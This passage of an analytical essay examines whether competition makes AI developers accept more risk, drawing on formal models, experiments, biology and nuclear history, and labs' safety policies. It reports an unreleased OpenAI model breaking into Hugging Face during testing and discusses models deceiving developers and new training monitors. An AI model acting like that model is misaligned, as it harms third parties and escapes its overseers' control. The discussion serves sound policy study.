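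A second model gives little support to the stronger claim that rivalry makes developers more careful than they would be alone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm's decision to stop is permanent and that the danger comes only from developing new technology. A firm wants to continue as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger proportion than the rate of disaster. If the firms can see each other stop, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop if it thought its rival had already stopped, but no earlier than a monopolist would stop.

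That second result depends on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain in profits from a firm's own next step. This is plausible if customers abandon the weaker product, but it would fail if a strong rival left the firm so little of the market that further progress was hardly worth the effort.

Competitors may also race when they expect the result to be bad for them. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, this happens when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Dziuda explained that firms still race "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that drops out suffers from a catastrophe just as much as one that stays in, so it may as well try to win. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, which are increasing their investment in AI while acknowledging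 that it could end in a global catastrophe.

These models differ from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mainly in how much one competitor can reduce the danger. If a leader can lower the danger by slowing down, a worse disaster gives it a stronger reason to do so. If the danger is the same whichever competitor wins, slowing down doesn't make the leader safer, so the severity of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. A company with one close rival is nearer to the first case, and a company with ten is nearer to the second. The leading American labs are in between, since several of them are closely matched.

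Whether a state races depends largely on how much worse it thinks disaster is than defeat. Armstrong and his co-authors treat the two as equally bad when *e* is 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) values them separately, so fear of uncontrolled AI can outweigh the benefit of a risky win. Governments in that model either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for simplicity, that pausing meant certain defeat by a rival with safe AI, and that racing meant winning unless there was a disaster. A government would then race only if it thought disaster less than about 6.7 times as bad as defeat (1 divided by 0.15). A leader who took extinction seriously would probably put the ratio far higher, unlike one who thought of the disaster as a serious industrial accident.

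### How much of the danger comes from racing

In Gan's baseline for three labs, impatience and disregard for harm to others explain less than a tenth of a racing lab's reluctance to accept delay, and the contest explains the rest. The contest has less influence if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 20% if it is done after the labs count all the harm they cause. If that chance is below about 12%, Gan can't attribute the labs' speed to the contest at all, because impatience and disregard for others would already make them go at least that fast.

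This matters because the typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5% to 10% in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. Those estimates aren't directly comparable with Gan's figure, because they cover every way that AI might develop and Gan's is for a sprint at full speed. Even so, the smaller someone thinks the danger is, the less they should expect an end to racing to achieve. If the danger is small, making developers pay for the harm they cause might achieve more than ending the race.

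Gan also changes the number of labs and how decisive the contest is:

| Labs and contest | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

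Adding a third lab raises the risk much more than adding a fourth. By the time the fourth joins, the labs are already close to the most they can spend on research, so more competition changes little. The table also assumes that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab added its own danger, each lab might spend less on research as the number grew, but the overall risk would still rise in the cases that Gan calculates.

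In Gan's model, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, competitors offset part of any improvement in safety. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule it would be about 4%. The model probably overstates this response, because Gan's labs lose no revenue when they take the extra computing power from their customers, whereas a real lab would hesitate to make paying customers wait.

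### What the models assume

All the results so far depend on the assumption that precautions slow progress. In the basic model, a team loses one unit of its score for every unit of safety. If it lost only half a unit, cutting safety would raise its score by half as much, which has the same effect as doubling μ. Two bitter rivals would then take full precautions, and the danger from five would fall from 80% to 60%. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest directing research towards kinds of AI in which taking risks brings little advantage.

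How much precautions slow a developer may also change as AI improves. Filtering a chatbot's answers might take a company a few days. Finding out whether a highly capable system is deceiving its developers could take months, and wouldn't make anyone buy the system sooner. A single number for the trade-off between safety and speed can't represent this difference, and the precautions that matter most for preventing a catastrophe could be the ones that take the longest.

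The second assumption is that the winner takes everything, or nearly everything. In the short races of Han and his co-authors, even if unsafe players were only 1% faster, unsafe play would spread at any risk of a setback up to about 67%, because a player who finishes slightly earlier gets the whole prize. Few markets are like that. Customers can switch to a better model that comes out a month later, and several AI companies already earn large revenues.

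*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Gan's table shows the same pattern for companies. In Gan's baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. The labs race hard even in this baseline, where those behind still have a good chance of winning.

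Firms can race even when there is no prize for winning. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms earn more when they are ahead, and they still race if the danger is low enough. Evidence that leads in AI are short and that nobody will dominate the market would therefore weaken the case that racing is dangerous, but not refute it.

The third assumption is that developers know how dangerous their technology is. Armstrong and his co-authors assume "a definite probability" of disaster, which depends only on the winner's precautions. Players in the repeated race know the chance of a setback. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms don't know which step will bring disaster, but they know the probability at every step. The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* learn over time to reduce the danger, but they always know how large it is.

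These models therefore show why a developer might accept a risk it knows about, which fits Fernández Domingos and Han's conclusion that competition changes the strategic value of taking a risk. They explain little about how developers assess risk, because no developer in them can save time by testing less or deceive itself about the results. A model of risk assessment would have to treat testing as a choice that takes time and may change the developer's mind. A developer that would release its system regardless of the results would have no selfish reason to test it.

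Poor assessment could also remove the restraint that the risk of a shared disaster provides. Suppose the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 face a true effective hazard of 1.2. If they knew this and were still within the safe level, they could pace themselves, and always racing at full speed would no longer be an equilibrium. If hurried testing led both to estimate the hazard at 0.4, they would race, each believing that this was in its own interest.

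## What experiments and earlier races show

The formal models predict what competitors would do if they knew the odds and followed their own interests. People often do neither, so we need to look at how they behave in races. Laboratory experiments allow controlled comparisons but have small stakes, so we also look at past races between scientists and between states, where the stakes were real but the conditions weren't controlled.

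Economists have long run tournament experiments, in which pay depends on rank. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise this work and report that people often take more risk when a gamble could improve their relative position, when they are unlikely to win, or when more of the prize goes to the winner. Suppose a player is 20 points behind with one turn left. A safe move earns 10 points, while a gamble has a one-in-five chance of earning 40 points and otherwise earns nothing. The gamble earns less on average, but it is the only way to win if the leader plays safe. These effects also vary with the rules, the players' gender and their past results. Few of these experiments resemble a technology race, in which a risky choice speeds a player up and the danger builds over time.

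### The 2026 race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an online game in which pairs of paid volunteers acted as companies racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The Unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more than the Safe one, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

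In return, players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

The payoff formulas in the paper give these average earnings, in points, for players who never change their choice:

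| Maximum risk | Each of two Safe players | Each of two Unsafe players | An Unsafe player against a Safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

At the two higher levels, playing Unsafe in every round against a Safe opponent looks like a bad strategy, but a single Unsafe move is very profitable. In a nine-round race at the 90% level, it creates a 10% risk of a setback and wins the whole prize instead of half. The rules therefore rewarded some risk-taking in every group.

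Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions: that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitudes to risk would influence how often they played Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, players at both risk levels chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

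The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests people do respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe play was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

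In an exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not commit to testing in advance, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high (a log-odds coefficient of about 0.61), which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The estimated size of this effect depends on the statistical method. The preregistered model, which accounts for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, gave a coefficient of only 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times as high. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of what looks like copying may therefore be a difference in how reckless the pairs were overall.

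The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper takes its title from it. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant. Players who had just played Unsafe did not become more careful when they were ahead.

Every participant had a rival, and Unsafe moves paid more in every round, so people might have chosen them just as often without competition. To measure the effect of racing itself, researchers would need another group to play alone under the same risks, perhaps with a prize for reaching a fixed number of steps. Losers also escaped the setback, so at the 90% level a player could do well by deliberately staying half a step behind, whereas coming second would not protect anyone from a shared hazard.

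### Role-playing games

Role-playing games are closer to the real situation but much less controlled. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. Each turn, they decide what their AI researchers will work on and take a few other actions, such as spying, poaching staff or proposing a treaty. They can keep some of these choices secret. If a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll partly determines whether it is safe.

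Between 2020 and 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games that simulated a race to build AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies close to the most advanced AI tended to leave safety research until the very end or try to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, and when they did, at least one party usually broke the agreement.

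Players on company teams spent time persuading governments that safety mattered, and American companies sometimes set up joint safety projects. But capability research helped a team immediately, while much of the benefit of safety research came only when the team deployed its final system. This gave teams a reason to postpone safety work even if they intended to do it.

The games have serious limits as evidence about real companies. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many of the players' actions, and wrote the paper with one other researcher. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they can say something was common but not exactly how common. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such people have often heard that AI races are dangerous and may play accordingly. Every game was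 also set up to resemble a race, so there is again no comparison with developers who have no rivals. The games are more useful for suggesting what to look for in real companies, such as safety work that starts late.

### Competition among structural biologists

The closest field measurement comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the team that publishes first gets more of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied whether fear of losing that credit made scientists hurry and do worse work.

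Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures. It includes measures of how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed structure fits those data, so the researchers could compare the quality of teams' work without judging it themselves. It also records when a team collected its data and when it submitted the structure. From these dates they could work out how long the last part of a project took and whether two teams had been working on the same protein at once.

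A scientist who fears a rival may hurry even if no rival exists, so Hill and Stein needed to measure how much competition scientists would expect. As a proxy, they predicted how often other researchers would cite each protein structure, using facts available before the work began, such as the number of existing papers about the protein. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

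The more promising proteins had about a 10% chance of ending up in a race, compared with 6% for the others. Teams finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. But the promising proteins might be harder to work on, which could explain the lower quality.

Work on promising proteins might be worse simply because those proteins are harder to map. To test this, Hill and Stein compared other researchers with publicly funded structural-genomics teams, whose job was to map a wide range of proteins. These teams cared less about publishing first, and only 19% of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83% for the other researchers. If difficulty were the only cause, quality should have fallen by the same amount in both groups. It fell less for the structural-genomics teams, and they spent more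 time on promising proteins, not less. After subtracting these teams' pattern from that of the other researchers, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on the most promising proteins by over four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. A drop of that size would leave an average structure better than only roughly a third of the others.

This comparison is close to the one we would like to make for AI companies, because it involves professionals doing similar work, with their careers at stake, under more and less competitive pressure. It is imperfect because the structural-genomics teams usually studied smaller and simpler proteins. Hill and Stein have to assume that any hidden difficulty affected both groups equally.

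The results of a simpler test are less clear. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner, but their structures were only 0.018 standard deviations worse, which is not a statistically significant difference. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a poor measure of how much competition scientists feared. This is plausible, because Hill and Stein could identify a race only if both teams came close to finishing. Still, the evidence that competition makes scientists hurry is stronger than the evidence about how much quality they lose.

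Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that varied competition directly. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing. Those scientists expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who thought they were probably alone. Their score on a list of planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. The difference was larger, between 5% and 10%, for the checks that take the most work, which were repeating the main experiment and running extra ones. The project was imaginary, and scientists may not like to admit they would skip checks.

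Scientists seem to hurry even though losing isn't disastrous. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. These teams received less attention than the winners, but they still received some. AI companies may therefore keep hurrying even if coming second is profitable.

### Nuclear weapons

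Nuclear weapons programmes faced much greater dangers than biology laboratories. We cannot compare them with programmes that had no rival, but we can ask what the people involved knew and whether competition gave them a reason to go ahead.

In 1942, American physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Edward Teller suggested that such a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air and set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

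The physicists checked whether a bomb could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations that made the reaction extremely unlikely. Teller and two colleagues later repeated the analysis with very generous estimates of how hot a bomb could get. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the air would always lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

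Even in the middle of a frightening race, the physicists took seriously a hazard that would have killed them along with everyone else. But the check barely slowed the project, because a few people could do the calculations while the others kept working. Compton never had to choose between a long delay and a German victory. Nobody outside the project could review the work. Teller and his colleagues wrote their report in 1946, a year after the first test, and it remained secret until 1973.

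Fear of Germany doesn't explain why the Manhattan Project kept going at full speed. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German programme was far from producing a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left after learning that Germany had given up on building one, but his colleagues carried on. Oppenheimer later testified that they had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

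The United States was still at war with Japan and had spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb project. Some American leaders were also thinking about the Soviet Union. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and the project's leaders wanted to test the bomb before the talks began. They kept to a date that their chief meteorologist had advised against because of thunderstorms, although they waited 90 minutes for the weather to improve. The new rivalry with the Soviet Union may therefore have increased the risk they accepted, but the war with Japan gave them another reason to hurry.

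People at Los Alamos also took known risks when there was little reason to rush. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core in August 1945 and May 1946, both after Japan had announced its surrender. Each man was moving material around the core by hand and knew that a slip could start a dangerous chain reaction. Familiarity with the work explains their risk-taking better than rivalry or ignorance does.

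Ignorance had a much larger role in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute very little, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which added to the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died later that year.

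The designers did not knowingly accept the risk of a 15-megaton explosion. They were under pressure to move fast, because the Soviet Union had tested a weapon with lithium fuel the previous August and the United States wanted a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. Working more slowly might have let them discover their mistake, but only if somebody had thought to study lithium-7 more carefully.

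The commanders did know about some of the danger from fallout. Forecasters told them before the test that the winds had become less favourable, but they went ahead. They also left people on Rongelap, although the US Navy had evacuated the islanders before much smaller tests in 1946. Waiting for better winds would have made almost no difference to the arms race, so their willingness to expose the islanders looks more like disregard for harm to others than an effect of competition.

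Competitors also took some precautions that could weaken them militarily. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, to prevent anyone from using them without permission. Some officers worried that the locks would stop the weapons from working when needed. The United States accepted that risk, and officials discussed the locks publicly, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt them too. An unauthorised launch could have started a war that destroyed both countries, so each side benefited if the other was careful. This shared interest later helped produce formal agreements.

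### What carries over to AI

Hill and Stein expect competition to lower quality in other fields if researchers agree on which projects are most valuable, if coming second puts them at a real disadvantage, and if extra time reliably improves the work. Frontier developers probably meet the first two conditions, since several are building similar systems and they can lose customers by launching late. Whether they meet the third depends on the safety problem. Another month of testing will usually reveal more ordinary faults in a model. It is much less clear that another month would let a company determine whether the model was deceiving it, because that may require a scientific breakthrough.

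In biology, later researchers restored most of the lost quality. The first improvement took about three years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that repeating the work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. AI companies can also fix many faults in the next version of a product. The biology results are therefore a better guide to everyday failures than to a catastrophe that can't be corrected afterwards.

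The atmospheric ignition problem was unusually easy to check because physicists could compare the energy fusion would produce with the energy the air would lose. No similar calculation exists for the risk that a new AI model will behave dangerously, so AI developers have to test for the dangers they can think of. Their situation is closer to that of Castle Bravo's designers. More time would help them most if they used it to look for mistakes in their assumptions. Hill and Stein's survey suggests that slow, expensive checks are the most likely to be dropped when a rival is close.

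## How AI companies' safety rules respond to rivals

A frontier developer's safety framework is the closest thing we have to a written record of how much risk it accepts. The rules are public, so outsiders can see when a company changes them and what reason it gives. Leading American developers have written exceptions into these rules in case their rivals are less careful, but there is much less evidence that they have used them.

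### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

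With OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company added an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
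4. It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

These conditions stop OpenAI from loosening its rules quietly or before anyone else does. But the third is easiest to meet when a rival has already released a dangerous model without safeguards, which is the situation the exception is for. Criminals can then use the rival's model, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI add less to the overall risk. How much the fourth condition requires depends on how careless the rival is. If the rival's filters stopped 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own from 95% to 25% and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, on the advice of an internal safety group.

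The exception may not last much longer. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to the company's new model and linked to the April 2025 version. There is no sign that OpenAI has published a replacement since, or that it has ever used the exception, which it would have to announce publicly.

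In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some precautions do society much less good if only one company takes them. This reservation is broader than OpenAI's exception, which OpenAI can use only after a rival releases something dangerous.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

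In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. The company made the policy more flexible in 2024 but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

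Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem, in which the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This could leave the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

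The same argument appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December. One of its thresholds covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thinks safety at this threshold requires protections strong enough that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to steal the model or get around its safeguards, and it recommends them for the whole industry. They would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic makes a weaker promise about what it will do itself, which is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses and to share what it learns about the threats with policymakers.

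An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to develop one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
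| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The first commitment resembles the behaviour of the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, who slows down until the rival catches up. But none of the three commitments requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation people fear most.

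The first two commitments also apply only to very advanced AI. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress doubles, or seems about to, and automated research is a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic clarified that progress at a steady pace would not meet this second test, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI's help.

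One reasonable defence of the new policy is that an unconditional promise isn't worth much if the company would break it under pressure, and a narrower one may be easier to keep. Anthropic can also do more than it promises. It clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when none of the three commitments applies.

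The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an undisclosed reason to go ahead. If it relies partly on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, it must publish how its capabilities and precautions compare with competitors'. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, however small its share of the total.

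The main weakness of Anthropic's policy is that it requires a delay only when the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a commitment applies, and in those cases it isn't bound. If every company had the same policy, each could truthfully say that it was waiting for proof that the others were being careful.

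The argument about adding little to the danger is also stronger for misuse than for accidents. If four companies already sell models that can help someone make a weapon, a fifth similar model may make little difference. But each company that trains a dangerous model adds another chance of an accident. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one company stops, that chance falls to 7.8%, so the company has removed nearly all of the risk it was creating. Pausing would fail to help only if it made the other companies more reckless, or if the company would otherwise have used its position to make them safer. Anthropic's case for carrying on therefore depends heavily on its influence over the industry.

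### Delays that companies chose

Companies sometimes hold back even when their rules don't require it. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest training run on hold.

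OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring checks every token, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing power the work requires, so the same chips can do about a sixth less. Companies rarely publish such a clear figure for how much a safety measure slows development. OpenAI accepted this slowdown while several rivals were close behind or ahead, which is evidence against the idea that competitive pressure always overrides safety. But it did so after a serious breach, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Clear signs of danger can evidently outweigh competitive pressure for a few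 weeks, but OpenAI's response doesn't show how much precaution it would have taken without them.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no particular incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With rivals that close to Anthropic, its commitment to delay when it has a clear lead probably didn't apply.

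Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

The six-week training delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and then use them in the delayed model.

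The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic applied it to every new model as AI took over more of its research. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used that group's model, so the estimates aren't independent. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

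These forecasts measure how much time the world gains, whereas the premise is about how much the company was willing to give up. Anthropic could lose customers because of a six-week delay even if the delay postponed a catastrophe by only two days. But if the company's research hardly slowed, it probably gave up little of its long-term position. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, so it had plenty of money when it delayed training. A reputation for caution may also help it win customers and staff. The delay is still evidence against the strongest version of the premise, in which competition prevents any developer from slowing down while its rivals are close, but it is weak evidence that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its place in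 the race.

Some delays are involuntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show what governments can make companies do, but not how much risk the companies would have accepted on their own.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks it can also improve safety. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

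This is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and can be choosy. But the only evidence here is one executive's account, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also points out that candidates may exaggerate their praise for a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance.

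A race to the top probably works best for precautions that are visible and easy to adopt. A rival can publish a similar report without falling behind, but it can't copy a six-week delay so easily. Anthropic's promise to learn from competitors has the same limit. It covers only precautions that would burden Anthropic no more than they burden the competitor, and it doesn't necessarily require a delay. If the most important precautions are slow and burdensome, the race could improve many things without improving those.

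Leading the race to the top may also speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to compete on capabilities as well as safety. The extra influence doesn't justify the acceleration if even the industry's best safety practice is far from good enough, especially since Amodei thinks a company can still have some influence from second place.

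Whether the bargain is good depends on how much Anthropic improves its rivals' precautions and how much it makes them hurry, and nobody has measured either. Suppose Anthropic cut the danger of each new model by 10% but brought dangerous models forward by a year. That could easily be a loss if researchers would have used the year to reduce the danger by more. If rivals would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, the same 10% would be a clear gain.

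### What people inside the companies say

The number of employees who have signed *Pacing the Frontier* has grown to 1,386. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Some added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment, also at OpenAI, worried that competitive pressure between countries would leave less and less margin for error.

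The signatories are well placed to know whether their employers feel pressure to hurry, and people at rival companies describe the same problem. But the statement describes pressure not to slow down, without identifying a precaution that any company dropped because of a rival. Signing it was also fairly easy, because the signatories asked the US government to support the development of tools for a future slowdown and didn't ask their employers to stop anything.

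In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face breach had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if similarly misaligned, could cause catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these problems, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument for giving safety research more time would hold even for a company without rivals, but rivals are why Anthropic can't take that much time alone.

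Amodei has an interest in the kind of slowdown he proposes. He says coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic could then be careful without losing customers, and companies already in the lead might find it easier to stay there. But someone really caught in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for the same thing, so his interest is a reason to look for other evidence, not to dismiss what he says.

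In November, Amodei again rejected a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Even if American companies could agree among themselves to slow down, fear of a rival would therefore limit how far he was willing to go. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI's leaders have since argued similarly that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground. They propose shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

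Even if these leaders are sincere, there is a strong objection to letting them set the pace, because they would decide how much danger everyone else must live with while their companies collect much of the benefit. Amodei himself wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects such decisions to be contentious, but he supports giving the government this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities. He would also go much further than Amodei and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

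### Is competition the cause or an excuse?

Anthropic openly gave competition as its reason for weakening its commitment, as we would expect if racing makes developers accept more risk. But it didn't point to a particular rival or release, and it said the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen. The change is therefore evidence that expected competition can affect a company's rules, but it isn't an example of a developer reducing its precautions because a rival had done so.

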